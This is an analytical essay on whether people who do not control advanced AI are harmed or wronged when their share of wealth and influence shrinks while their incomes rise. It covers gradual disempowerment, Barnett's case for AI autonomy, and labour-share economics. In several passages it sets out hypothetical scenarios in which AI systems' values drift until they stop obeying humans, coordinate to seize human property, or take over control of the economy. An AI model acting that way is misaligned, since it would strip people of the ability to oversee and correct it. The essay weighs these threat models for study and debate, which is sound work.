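# Is a Shrinking Share of Influence Harmless If Everyone Grows Richer? Sufficiency and Rising-Tide Arguments About Advanced AI

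## The claim and the terms it needs

The rising-tide argument about advanced AI holds that people who do not control the technology have no grounds for complaint when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, so long as they themselves grow richer and safer. It draws on the older, more general argument that a change which leaves everyone better off wrongs no one, even if some gain far more than others. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad*, a 2025 blog essay, makes this argument. It claims that most people have little influence to lose, and that transfer payments and a "general rising tide" of scientific advance could greatly improve their lives while AI systems take over the running of the economy and the state. Critics answer that influence matters only relative to other people's, that safety depends on relative power, and that wide gaps make it more likely that the powerful will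 later seize what others have.

Suppose that owners, who control capable AI, and outsiders, who do not, split an economy of 100 units evenly. The economy then grows to 10,000 units, of which the outsiders have 500 and the owners 9,500.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times larger |
| Outsiders' amount | 50 | 500 | 10 times larger |
| Owners' amount | 50 | 9,500 | 190 times larger |
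| Outsiders' share | 50% | 5% | down by nine-tenths |

The figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The outsiders have made an absolute gain, which means they have more income, health or safety than before, regardless of what others have. They have also undergone a relative decline, which means their share of the total is smaller than before. Nobody in the debate denies that both can happen at once. The disagreement is over what complaint, if any, the outsiders can fairly make.

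### Three versions of the claim

"A shrinking share is harmless" can mean that relative decline does not make the people whose share shrinks worse off (the welfare version), does not wrong them (the justice version), or does not put them in danger (the security version). Evidence for one version is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. Evidence that incomes will rise, for example, bears only on the welfare version.

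Suppose the outsiders reach their 500 by selling land and shares to the owners, freely and at a good price. The case passes on welfare because they are much richer, and on justice because it is hard to name anyone who wronged them. It fails on security because the owners now control the police, the courts and the power grid, and could take the money back next year.

A different case fails only on justice. In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, Lovett (2025) imagines a people who install a benevolent and competent dictator. The dictator makes better policy than they would have made and may protect their rights better than a democracy would. Everyone gains, and everyone is safe as long as the benevolence lasts. Lovett still holds that the dictator's subjects are in an objectionable relationship of inferior to superior.

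Welfare can also fall while incomes rise. In *The limits of inequality*, Power (2026) asks why people feel left behind in societies that are richer than almost any before them. If comparing themselves with the owners made the outsiders miserable enough, their lives could get worse even if their incomes grew tenfold and no one took anything from them. The strength of that effect at such incomes is an empirical question, and the fact that people feel left behind does not show that growth made their lives worse overall.

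### Harming and wronging

Harming people means setting back their interests, so that their lives go worse, while wronging them means doing something they have a valid claim against. A boxer's punch can harm an opponent without wronging them because, as Lovett points out, people who step into the ring waive their claim against being hit.

The reverse case, in which someone is wronged without being made worse off, matters more here. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) takes an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger opens your front door with burglary keys that leave the lock intact, puts on lint-free pajamas and a hairnet, naps in your bed and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, but almost everyone agrees that the stranger has wronged you.

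The nap example is evidence against a premise of the rising-tide argument. The argument goes from "this change set back none of the outsiders' interests" to "this change did not wrong them", which follows only if an act must set back someone's interests in order to wrong them. Philosophers call that premise the injury hypothesis. One could try to defend it by counting more things as interests. David Owens proposes that people have an interest in its *being a wrong* for others to use their property without consent. Healey replies that this only names what needed explaining, since it is unclear how its being a wrong makes anyone's life go better.

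Healey prefers to drop the premise. On a contractualist view, which judges acts by principles that no one could reasonably reject, your interests in privacy and autonomy give you grounds to reject a rule that would let strangers use your bed. You are therefore entitled to expect people to stay out, and anyone who violates that expectation wrongs you, whether or not the visit harmed you. Your interests still explain why the visit wrongs you, but they do so indirectly, by justifying a rule against it.

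Healey mentions one more way to save the injury hypothesis but does not pursue it. Perhaps people have an interest in control for its own sake, so the napper did set back an interest after all. But this creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the hypothesis in the AI case, because losing influence may then harm the outsiders directly, whatever their income.

None of this shows that the owners wrong the outsiders. The napper broke a rule that any householder can insist on, and a critic of the rising-tide argument has to find a comparable claim for the outsiders. Lovett offers one, arguing that adults have a claim that others not hold unequal power over them, and that wealth is such power because the rich can pay other people to do what they want. On this view, the claim stands even if the rich mostly use their money to improve lives. Lovett's example is a doctor who alone holds the cure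 for your fatal illness and will supply it if you become a servant. Withholding the cure would leave you no worse off than before, yet the doctor has power over you. Outsiders who live on payments that the owners could stop are in a somewhat similar position.

Lovett's principle, however, condemns practically every inequality of wealth between adults, even small ones, and Lovett accepts that only full material equality would remove the objection. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff holds instead that unequal power is acceptable when the rights and well-being of the weaker party justify it, and Lovett uses the benevolent dictator as a counterexample to this view. A reader who shares the reaction to the dictator but not the demand for strict equality needs some account of which inequalities of power count, and much of the argument over the justice version is about that.

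### Power to do things and power over others

Influence here means the ability to affect what happens, including collective decisions, laws and the use of resources. Wealth does not automatically bring influence. Outsiders with 5% of the economy might cast half the votes in a state that counts them honestly, or they might have no say at all. The 5% in the example is a share of resources, and treating it as a share of influence is a mistake.

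In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes *power-to* from *power-over*. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, especially to build a flourishing life. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. It can be benign, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their good. Bales calls it *domination* when it is illegitimate.

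Only domination, or power-over, has what Bales calls a dual nature, meaning that one party cannot gain it without another losing it. Power-to can increase without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. A common argument that humans will lose power as AI advances fails because its two premises use "power" in different senses. The first premise, that AI systems will gain power, is about power-to. The second, that when one side gains power another loses it, is true only of power-over.

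Someone who accepts the rising-tide argument can make the opposite mistake and conclude that because the outsiders' power-to has grown, perhaps tenfold if prices hold steady, no one has gained power over them. Before the change the owners had one unit to spend for each unit the outsiders had, and afterwards they have nineteen. Whether that gives the owners power over the outsiders depends on what money can buy and what the law forbids. Bales notes that one way to gain power over others is to use power-to for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a disagreement among theorists about whether power-over is just one kind of power-to or a separate concept. An assessor can ask about both without settling that question.

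Bales adds another kind of loss, *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilization. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. The humans can do everything they need for good lives, and perhaps no one orders them about, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales leaves it partly open whether to call this disempowerment, because that depends on whether the loss is bad. The case is about humanity and AI systems, but it is easy to restate with two groups of people.

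### Where AI comes in

In real life, the outsiders are everyone who neither owns the leading AI systems nor directs the companies and governments that run them. Using AI at work does not make someone an insider. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the number of people who control the leading companies and the dominant AI countries in the dozens. By that estimate, nearly everyone is an outsider, including most citizens of the countries that build the technology.

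The outsiders' share can shrink even if AI systems follow their owners' instructions exactly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that pay for labor has made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century. Shops serve consumers because consumers have money, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. An AI system that does the same work for less money breaks that link. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone.

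Kulveit and colleagues go on to make a larger claim, known as the gradual disempowerment thesis. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests for two reasons. People influence them explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people in order to function. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive, and one that depends on them as soldiers and police has to consider that they may refuse an order. If AI supplies the revenue and the force, that need goes away. People may still vote, but the state has less to lose by ignoring them. The result would be a slow loss of human influence over all these institutions, without any AI system or person having planned it.

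The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such states do act more independently of their people, but they still need human officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has ever seen a society that did not need people. The thesis therefore extrapolates from partial cases, and its strength depends on how much of institutions' good behavior came from needing people rather than from law, habit and conviction.

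The thesis has a milder and a more severe form, and the numerical example illustrates the milder one. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep considerable wealth while their economic influence dwindles, and fast growth may hide the change. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues see a particular danger in state payments, the obvious remedy for lost wages. If the outsiders' 500 units come from the state, they depend on its money while it no longer depends on their taxes. The payments improve their welfare but may make them less secure.

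Writers disagree about who would hold the other 9,500 units. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the control to pass to AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this unconvincing, because humans own capital and would receive its income. It predicts extreme concentration of power among a few people if AI reliably does what its owners want, and roughly estimates that the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence, and does not specify how any remaining influence is spread among them. The outsiders' share is 5% whether AI systems or a few people hold the rest. The verdict on the justice version may differ between these two cases, because a complaint of being wronged requires someone responsible, who is easier to identify among a few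 dozen owners than in a drift that nobody chose.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

The first question is whether the absolute gains are real, because the rising-tide argument fails if AI would leave the outsiders with 40 units instead of 500. If the gains are real, the next question is whether "enough" is the right standard. Sufficientarians think it is, and hold that gaps above an adequate level matter little or not at all. "Better off" also needs a baseline, since 500 units is a great improvement on 50 but a poor result compared with the 5,000 that an even split would have given.

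Influence may be a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. If so, people with ten times the money may have less influence than before. The security of the 500 depends on what reasons the owners have to leave them alone and whether those reasons last. Even outsiders who are rich, respected and permanently safe might ask for a larger part in deciding what the other 95% is used for, which raises the question of whether a share of the future matters apart from welfare.

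## Why some people think a shrinking share does no harm

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works to automate labor, has argued in detail that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. Barnett made the argument in an essay, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), and three weeks later, in January 2025, posted a shorter version as a comment on the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

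The argument starts from the historical observation that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows. Barnett's main example is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution, though the new wealth mostly did not come at its members' expense. Some aristocrats invested in industry and did very well, and many of the others kept or improved their standard of living. Barnett gives no figures, so the example shows how a class could decline without ruining its members, but not how often that happened. The general point is that the economy is not zero-sum, so humans and AI systems that want different things can still both benefit from trade.

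A forum user, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett replied that retirees live comfortably on savings, investments and state support, and that humans could likewise live off land, businesses and shares. Turner also asked what "lawfully" would mean once humans were weak in the courts and in the use of force. Barnett answered that every individual is already in that position. The rest of humanity could easily kill you or take your possessions, but you probably do not live in fear of this because the law protects you.

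Barnett defends only what the essay calls *peaceful disempowerment*, in which humans lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority, but AI systems do not steal their property, make the planet unlivable or strip them of their legal rights. Much of the conclusion is therefore true by definition, since a decline that left people destitute would not count as peaceful. Anyone applying the argument to a real case must first show that the decline will be peaceful and stay peaceful. Barnett expects a peaceful decline because AI systems with the legal freedom to earn and own things could get what they want without the risks of a rebellion.

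A handover of power to AI that starts peacefully may not end peacefully, as one of Barnett's own scenarios illustrates. In a 2025 thread, *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit quotes a prediction that Barnett wrote two years earlier. In it, humans retire and give AI systems real control but keep their titles, the systems' values slowly drift, and the systems eventually stop following human instructions. Barnett replied that this was still the best guess at how things could go wrong, but that the original comment should have distinguished violent from peaceful disempowerment.

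Barnett borrowed the comparison with the aristocracy from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which draws the opposite lesson from it. In this comparison, humans who owned all the capital would be an aristocracy living off a productive AI population. The real aristocracy went from ruling society to being a minor player within one or two centuries. Both writers expect the class to decline but disagree about whether its members should mind.

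The comparison fits humanity as a whole better than it fits the outsiders, because humanity starts out owning everything. An aristocrat who lost political power still had an estate, but many outsiders have little to sell except their labor. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Barnett's essay, adds that the classes below the aristocracy gained their share by earning wages. AI systems probably could not do the same, because they are so easy to copy that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Barnett thinks their pay might stay higher for a while, or indefinitely if regulation made new systems expensive to create. If Finnveden is right, humans keep the wealth, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects only a few people to own it.

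People without capital would need some other income. In the 2025 thread, Barnett lists welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, and jobs such as childcare in which customers may prefer a human. Barnett thinks that, given enough abundance, these sources and investment income would give most people at least an adequate standard of living. But people with neither property nor such a job would depend on other people's generosity.

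### Retirement under a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson made the comparison with retirement much earlier. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want people they liked, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence. They would not look for a nation of short, sickly people to whom they could feel superior, or consult surveys of national values. Someone choosing a place to retire would want the same qualities in a country, but would care less about whether the locals had a use for their skills.

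Hanson argues that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be choosing a place to retire and should care mainly about whether the robots respect property. If the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves, Hanson expects humans' retirement income to buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. In *Retiring Humans*, another post on the blog, Hanson describes a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their things. Hanson believes there are economic reasons as well.

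The economist Bryan Caplan challenged this in a 2016 exchange on Econlib about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. The book describes an economy run by ems, which are human minds copied into computers that run fast enough to experience millennia in one human year. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that ordinary humans would become the retirees of that world, provided that they and the ems share legal and financial systems and keep many social ties. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure would be around 40% per human year, which implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that the book says little about what happens after the em era, which lasts a year or two.

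Caplan assumes in his arithmetic that the risk is the same in every generation. If respect for human property became a habit, the risk would fall over time and the total could stay small. But a small risk that stays constant becomes likely over enough generations, so an assessor who judges the outsiders safe should specify the period that judgment covers.

Caplan was not worried about humans losing their central role as such. Caplan wrote that as long as humans own most of the em economy, feeling sorry for them is like feeling sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they do not assemble cars. This is a fair point about owners, but it does not apply to people who hold no shares.

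### Plenty for everyone, galaxies for a few

In January 2026 two writers replied to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. The essay predicts that once machines replace human labor, those who are richest at the time will end up owning nearly everything, unless governments tax capital heavily.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts in *AI and the Human Condition* that it would matter who owns the robots if they could do every job and so provide every service to everyone. Thompson concedes that people judge their lives by comparison. Thompson's first flight, at age ten, felt like a mark of status in small-town Wisconsin, where many friends had never flown, but anyone can now see private jets on Instagram. Still, Thompson argues that if envy survives in a world of plenty, so will people's desire for other people, which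 will create work for humans. Here Thompson treats objections to inequality as a matter of envy and leaves out the worry that whoever owns the robots could switch them off.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *Dos Capital* and argues that people's absolute level of consumption matters most. Patel objects to a future in which Larry Page's heirs own galaxies, even if everyone else has an income of 10 million a year. Mowshowitz thinks that future would be perfectly fine. He would happily accept a thousand times today's wealth and an end to aging and death while others owned galaxies.

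That acceptance depends on a stable political and economic order and on solving the other dangers of advanced AI, so that people can enjoy their income in peace. It also depends on some redistribution, because people with no capital and no work would otherwise starve. Mowshowitz expects a very small tax to be enough. In the earlier example of an economy that grows to 10,000 units, a 0.5% tax would raise 50 units, which is what the outsiders had to begin with.

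Mowshowitz does not expect the conditions to be met. *Dos Capital* grants them only for the sake of argument and calls the resulting world absurd, because AI systems would probably end up in control of it. It also accepts that great wealth soon turns into power. Thompson, too, finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain under human control and today's property law. Neither writer's argument is therefore evidence that the outsiders would be safe. Both think abundance would be worth having even in a very unequal world, but they doubt that such a world would come about.

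### The case in four premises

The defenders' case combines four premises:

1. The people whose share shrinks make real absolute gains.
2. Having enough is what matters, so people who have enough cannot complain that others have more.
3. They are no worse off than they would have been under the alternative.
4. Law keeps the weaker side safe, so they keep what they have gained.

The conclusion is that a shrinking share neither harms nor wrongs them. No one in this group defends all four equally.

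| | 1. Real gains | 2. Enough is what matters | 3. No worse than the alternative | 4. Law protects the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Argues for it | Leans toward it | Argues for it | Depends on it heavily |
| Hanson | Assumes it | Implies it | Does not discuss it | Depends on it heavily |
| Mowshowitz | Grants it for argument's sake | Depends on it heavily | Does not discuss it | Makes it a condition and doubts it |
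| Thompson | Assumes it | Depends on it heavily | Barely discusses it | Doubts that today's property law would last |

The comments on Barnett's essay *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024) include a choice between two gambles that illustrates Barnett's attitude to the second premise. The first gives a 99% chance of 1% of control over the universe, and the second gives a 10% chance of 90%. Barnett would personally prefer the first under a wide range of assumptions, even though the expected share is about nine times larger in the second.

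For the third premise, Barnett compares fast and slow AI development. Faster progress could save billions of lives through medicine, and Barnett doubts that a pause would do much to prevent a violent takeover. This shows at most that the outsiders do better than they would with a delay. The comparison leaves out a world in which AI arrives just as quickly and more people share in the proceeds.

If the first and fourth premises are true, the outsiders become richer and stay richer. To conclude that they are owed nothing more, one also needs the second premise or the third, and either suffices. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough need not consider alternatives, and someone who thinks that only being made worse off gives grounds for complaint needs no threshold.

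The premises may also interfere with each other. A reader of *Dos Capital* objected that very unequal societies tend to lose the stability that property rights depend on, because many of their members feel they have no stake in the existing order. If so, the gap that people should ignore according to the second premise could undermine the law that the fourth premise depends on.

### Benefits to AI systems are a separate matter

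Most people in the industrializing countries of Barnett's historical example were not aristocrats, and they largely gained. Barnett thinks AI systems could be in a similar position, because they may well have preferences and experiences that matter morally, and it should make no difference that their minds are not biological. We let children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own goals, and Barnett sees no principled reason to deny the same freedom to a sufficiently sophisticated AI.

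This is an argument that the outcome would be good overall, judged impartially. It could succeed even if humans lost a great deal, as long as AI systems gained more. Conversely, humans could benefit greatly from machines that feel nothing. In a comment on Barnett's 2025 essay, Guillaume Corlouer raises the possibility that highly capable AI systems have no conscious experience. That would make the case for their moral standing much weaker but leave humans no worse off. Barnett separates the claim that the outcome would be good overall from the claim that it would be good for humans, both in the essay and in an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. An assessor who conflates the two might find that AI systems would flourish and wrongly conclude that the outsiders had lost nothing.

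The impartial argument changes if the winners are human owners. The Industrial Revolution moved wealth and influence from a small class toward a much larger population, but if a few dozen people came to control advanced AI, wealth and influence would move in the opposite direction. An impartial observer would then probably favor a more even split, since extra wealth does less for people who are already very rich. Large numbers of AI systems whose welfare counted could change that conclusion, but only if they received a good part of the gains.

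### One weak person and a weak class

Barnett is right that each person is far weaker than everyone else combined, but everyone else does not usually act together. Someone who wants to rob you faces millions of people who are about as strong as the robber, gain nothing from the robbery, and would be in danger themselves if it went unpunished.

The outsiders would not have that protection against the owners acting as a group, because the people strong enough to stop a seizure would be the ones who profited from it. The owners could also keep enforcing property rights among themselves while denying them to outsiders. *Dos Capital* suggests that AI systems might treat humans this way, and adds that this has often happened to groups with wealth but little power. A commenter on *Retiring Humans* points out that robots would have an obvious dividing line to coordinate around, since robots and humans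 are easy to tell apart.

Ordinary people today also have some strength as a group. In the thread on Kulveit's page, one participant argues that the powerful always needed the labor of the masses and still treated them badly, until firearms made mass armies worth having. AI weapons would remove that advantage. Kulveit doubts that force is so special, since a state with enough money can hire mercenaries, and thinks economic power and culture also restrain modern armies. On either account, the law's protection of a single citizen depends partly on what citizens can do together.

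Barnett responded to this objection in a 2024 essay. He argued that while laws deter a lone thief, a shared norm restrains a whole group from robbing another. AI systems would "get old" as better ones replaced them, so they would have reason to oppose a norm of robbing the obsolete. Similarly, people generally don't seize the savings of the very old, who could not physically defend them. A commenter, Marcel D, objected that one system's restraint would barely affect whether the norm survived, so a rational system would grab what it could before the others did. Barnett replied that no single system could carry out a mass seizure. The systems would have to decide on it together, and as a group they would have reason not to do it.

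That answers the case of a lone defector, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Once some generation of AI learns to build successors that share its goals, it no longer has to fear them, so it loses its reason to protect the obsolete. Barnett doubts that any generation will do this well enough to stop worrying.

Even if Barnett is right about that, the comparison with old age is imperfect. Young people support the property rights of the old because they expect to be old themselves. An AI system can become obsolete, but it cannot become human, so a rule that allowed taking only from humans would not threaten the systems that adopted it. Human owners could become outsiders themselves if a rival displaced them, which gives them some reason for restraint, though less if their position is more secure.

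Barnett also asks why stronger countries do not regularly expropriate small ones if power settles everything. Other commenters point to how humans treat animals, and Barnett answers that animals share no legal system with us and cannot make contracts. But Maxwell Tabarrok, who largely agrees with Barnett, notes that Europeans in the sixteenth-century Americas often chose to take land by conquest even though they could buy large tracts for a few manufactured goods.

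## Whether people who do not control AI would in fact grow richer

Defenders of the rising-tide argument mostly assume that people who do not control AI would make real absolute gains. Most people live on their pay, so whether they would gain depends first on what happens to wages when machines can do their work.

### Why capital has raised wages so far

A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van until someone drives it, so when every firm in town buys vans, the firms bid up drivers' pay. Vans and drivers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If the vans drive themselves, they become substitutes for drivers. The eleventh van then delivers as much as the tenth, and no firm will pay a driver more than a self-driving van would cost for the same work.

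The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. Capital here means everything productive except labor. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. As capital accumulates, its owners' share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

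In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below 1 and that AI will eventually push it above 1. They were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who held that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and each hour of work earned more, which limited the growth in inequality. They argue that this correction will end once machines can do everything people do, because robots will then stay useful as their numbers grow, and the share of income that goes to their owners will approach 100%.

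This conclusion is about shares. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that absolute wages may even be very high under full automation. If Trammell and Patel are right, the share held by people who do not control AI will almost certainly shrink without heavy redistribution, but it remains open whether those people will become poorer.

### How unequal incomes could become

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For two groups that each divide their income equally among their members, it equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. If the outsiders in the running example are 99% of the people, the coefficient rises from 0.49 to 0.94 as their share of income falls from 50% to 5%.

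Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US holdings of public stocks | Over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (an illustration) | 0.95 |

If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect even more inequality than that, because rich and poor people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots. Companies would gain more, and in 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of public stocks, while the bottom half owned 1%.

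The figure of 0.95 describes an economy in which everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return; it is not a forecast from data. Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved more or had access to better investments, as they do now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

None of these figures shows how much anyone has. In the running example the coefficient nearly doubles while the outsiders become ten times richer.

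### Falling wages in a growing economy

Although Barnett defends the rising-tide argument, he is pessimistic about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. A standard model of production informs these guesses but does not generate them:

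Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor (including AI systems that do human work), K is physical capital, and W is land, which stands for any essential resource that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labor and capital both grow a hundredfold while land and technology stay the same, output grows about 63-fold, but the wage falls by 37%. Technology would have to improve by 58% to restore the wage.

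Technology might well improve that much, and Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after such AI arrives. But progress has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett expects scarce land and energy to push wages down once progress slows, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. In that era, wages stopped falling at subsistence because people who earned less starved, which made labor scarcer. AI systems would remove this floor, since they can keep working for whatever covers their energy costs. They could bid up the price of land until people could no longer afford enough food on their wages.

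A common reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning they would give up less than AI systems by producing it. Barnett accepts that both sides gain from such trade, but the principle does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to eat. People also could not simply go back to producing things in the old way. As the economist David Friedman points out, they would have to bid land, raw materials and capital away from their new uses, which people who own only their labor could not do. Friedman quotes David Ricardo, who described the problem two centuries ago using the example of a farmer who can feed horses with the food of fifty laborers. The farmer may produce more by switching to horses, but the laborers are then worse off.

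The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. That would require either that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or that capital keeps growing without limit relative to labor. Capital can do that only if the yearly earnings of a new machine always exceed the value it loses plus the return savers demand. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete quickly, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want 3%, a new machine must return more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise capital stops growing, perhaps when the owners' share reaches 70% or 80%. In the running example, labor would still earn 2,000 units if owners took 80%, or 20 times the entire old economy.

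A large labor share of income would benefit people who do not control AI only if people did the labor. Albrecht counts AI as capital, while Barnett counts it as labor. In Barnett's equation, labor's share stays at 60% however low human wages fall, because AI systems do most of the work and their owners collect the pay. Albrecht also expects scarce land to limit the growth of capital, whereas Barnett expects it to drive down wages.

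Much therefore depends on whether people keep some valuable tasks that AI cannot do more cheaply. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, some work always remains for people if tasks can become complex without limit, but otherwise machines eventually reach the limit and labor's share collapses. Korinek and Suh also consider reserving jobs such as priest or judge for humans, which could keep wages growing but would lower output. Nottingham, crediting Trammell, raises the difficulty for the hopeful version that higher human wages let a company save more by automating whatever people still do.

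### Living on capital

People whose labor has lost its value could still gain from capital income, transfers or cheaper goods.

People can grow richer from capital income only if they own assets that become more productive and don't have to sell them to cover living costs. Even a small holding might be enough. If all 10,000 units in the running example went to owners of capital and the outsiders held 1% of the capital, they would receive 100 units, twice what they had at the start. But only outsiders who own capital would receive that income, and Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022.

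People in poor countries would be in a weaker position. Those countries have caught up by combining imported equipment with cheap labor, and this would stop working once labor was no longer scarce. Natural resources would not make up for that loss soon, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of them.

### Living on transfers

Transfers can reach people who own nothing. Suppose the outsiders lose all their other income and the state supports them by taxing the whole economy. The tax rate it needs depends on how much the economy has grown:

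| Size of the economy | Tax to give outsiders 50 units, as before | Tax to give them 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

*Dos Capital* claims that a very small tax could make everyone rich, and this is correct if the economy grows large enough. But if wages collapse when the economy has only doubled, the state would have to tax a quarter of all income just to keep people who do not control AI at their previous income. The timing of the wage loss therefore matters as much as the eventual size of the economy.

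The table assumes that the state can collect the tax, that it chooses to keep paying people it may not need (the Gulf monarchies offer some evidence on this), and that the tax does not shrink the economy. The tax could be hard to collect because robot factories can operate almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at a 100% return. They conclude that governments would have to coordinate their taxes on capital.

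Albrecht argues that even a worldwide capital tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less. Firms then have fewer machines for people to work with, and wages fall. This harm is serious while people still earn wages. Once wages are close to zero, people who do not control AI have little left to lose from a further fall, and the main drawback of the tax is slower growth.

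*Dos Capital* reports a reply from the economist Tom Holden, who holds that inequality in consumption matters and inequality in wealth does not. He would tax consumption rather than capital, because taxing capital discourages investment. Suppose the owners reinvest 9,000 of their 9,500 units and consume the other 500. If the outsiders spend all 500 of their units, both groups consume the same amount. For someone who cares only about living standards, this makes a 19-to-1 income gap much less alarming.

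It also makes the tax harder to rely on. A 10% tax on the owners' consumption would raise 50 units, and they could pay less by postponing their spending. Trammell and Patel agree that a consumption tax could equalize income after tax, but they warn that the rich may wait to spend until the tax is low if the state cannot commit to a rate. The tax would also leave ownership of the capital unchanged, which matters to anyone concerned about influence as well as consumption.

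### Cheaper goods and expensive land

Falling prices can make people richer even when their pay falls. Friedman notes that a worker who has to take a job at half the pay loses nothing if everything costs a quarter of what it used to. The worker could buy twice as much as before.

Whether people who do not control AI would grow richer depends on which prices fall. Suppose a household spends half its money on goods that become 75% cheaper and the other half on food and housing, which double in price because AI systems compete for land and energy. Its usual purchases now cost 12.5% more. If its income also halves, it can afford only 44% of them, and if it has no income, it gains nothing from lower prices.

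The threat from land and energy may be distant. Trammell and Patel expect most income to go to owners of natural resources only when solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world. Outsiders could therefore enjoy a long period of cheap goods and still be priced out of essentials later, so anyone who claims that they will grow richer should say by when.

### What has happened so far

Labor's share of US business income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. AI cannot explain most of the fall, because the share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Economists disagree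 about how much of the long decline reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income, according to the International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

Labor's share has also fallen on a broader measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. But total pay can rise even as labor's share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 53%, total pay rises as long as the economy grows by more than about 13%.

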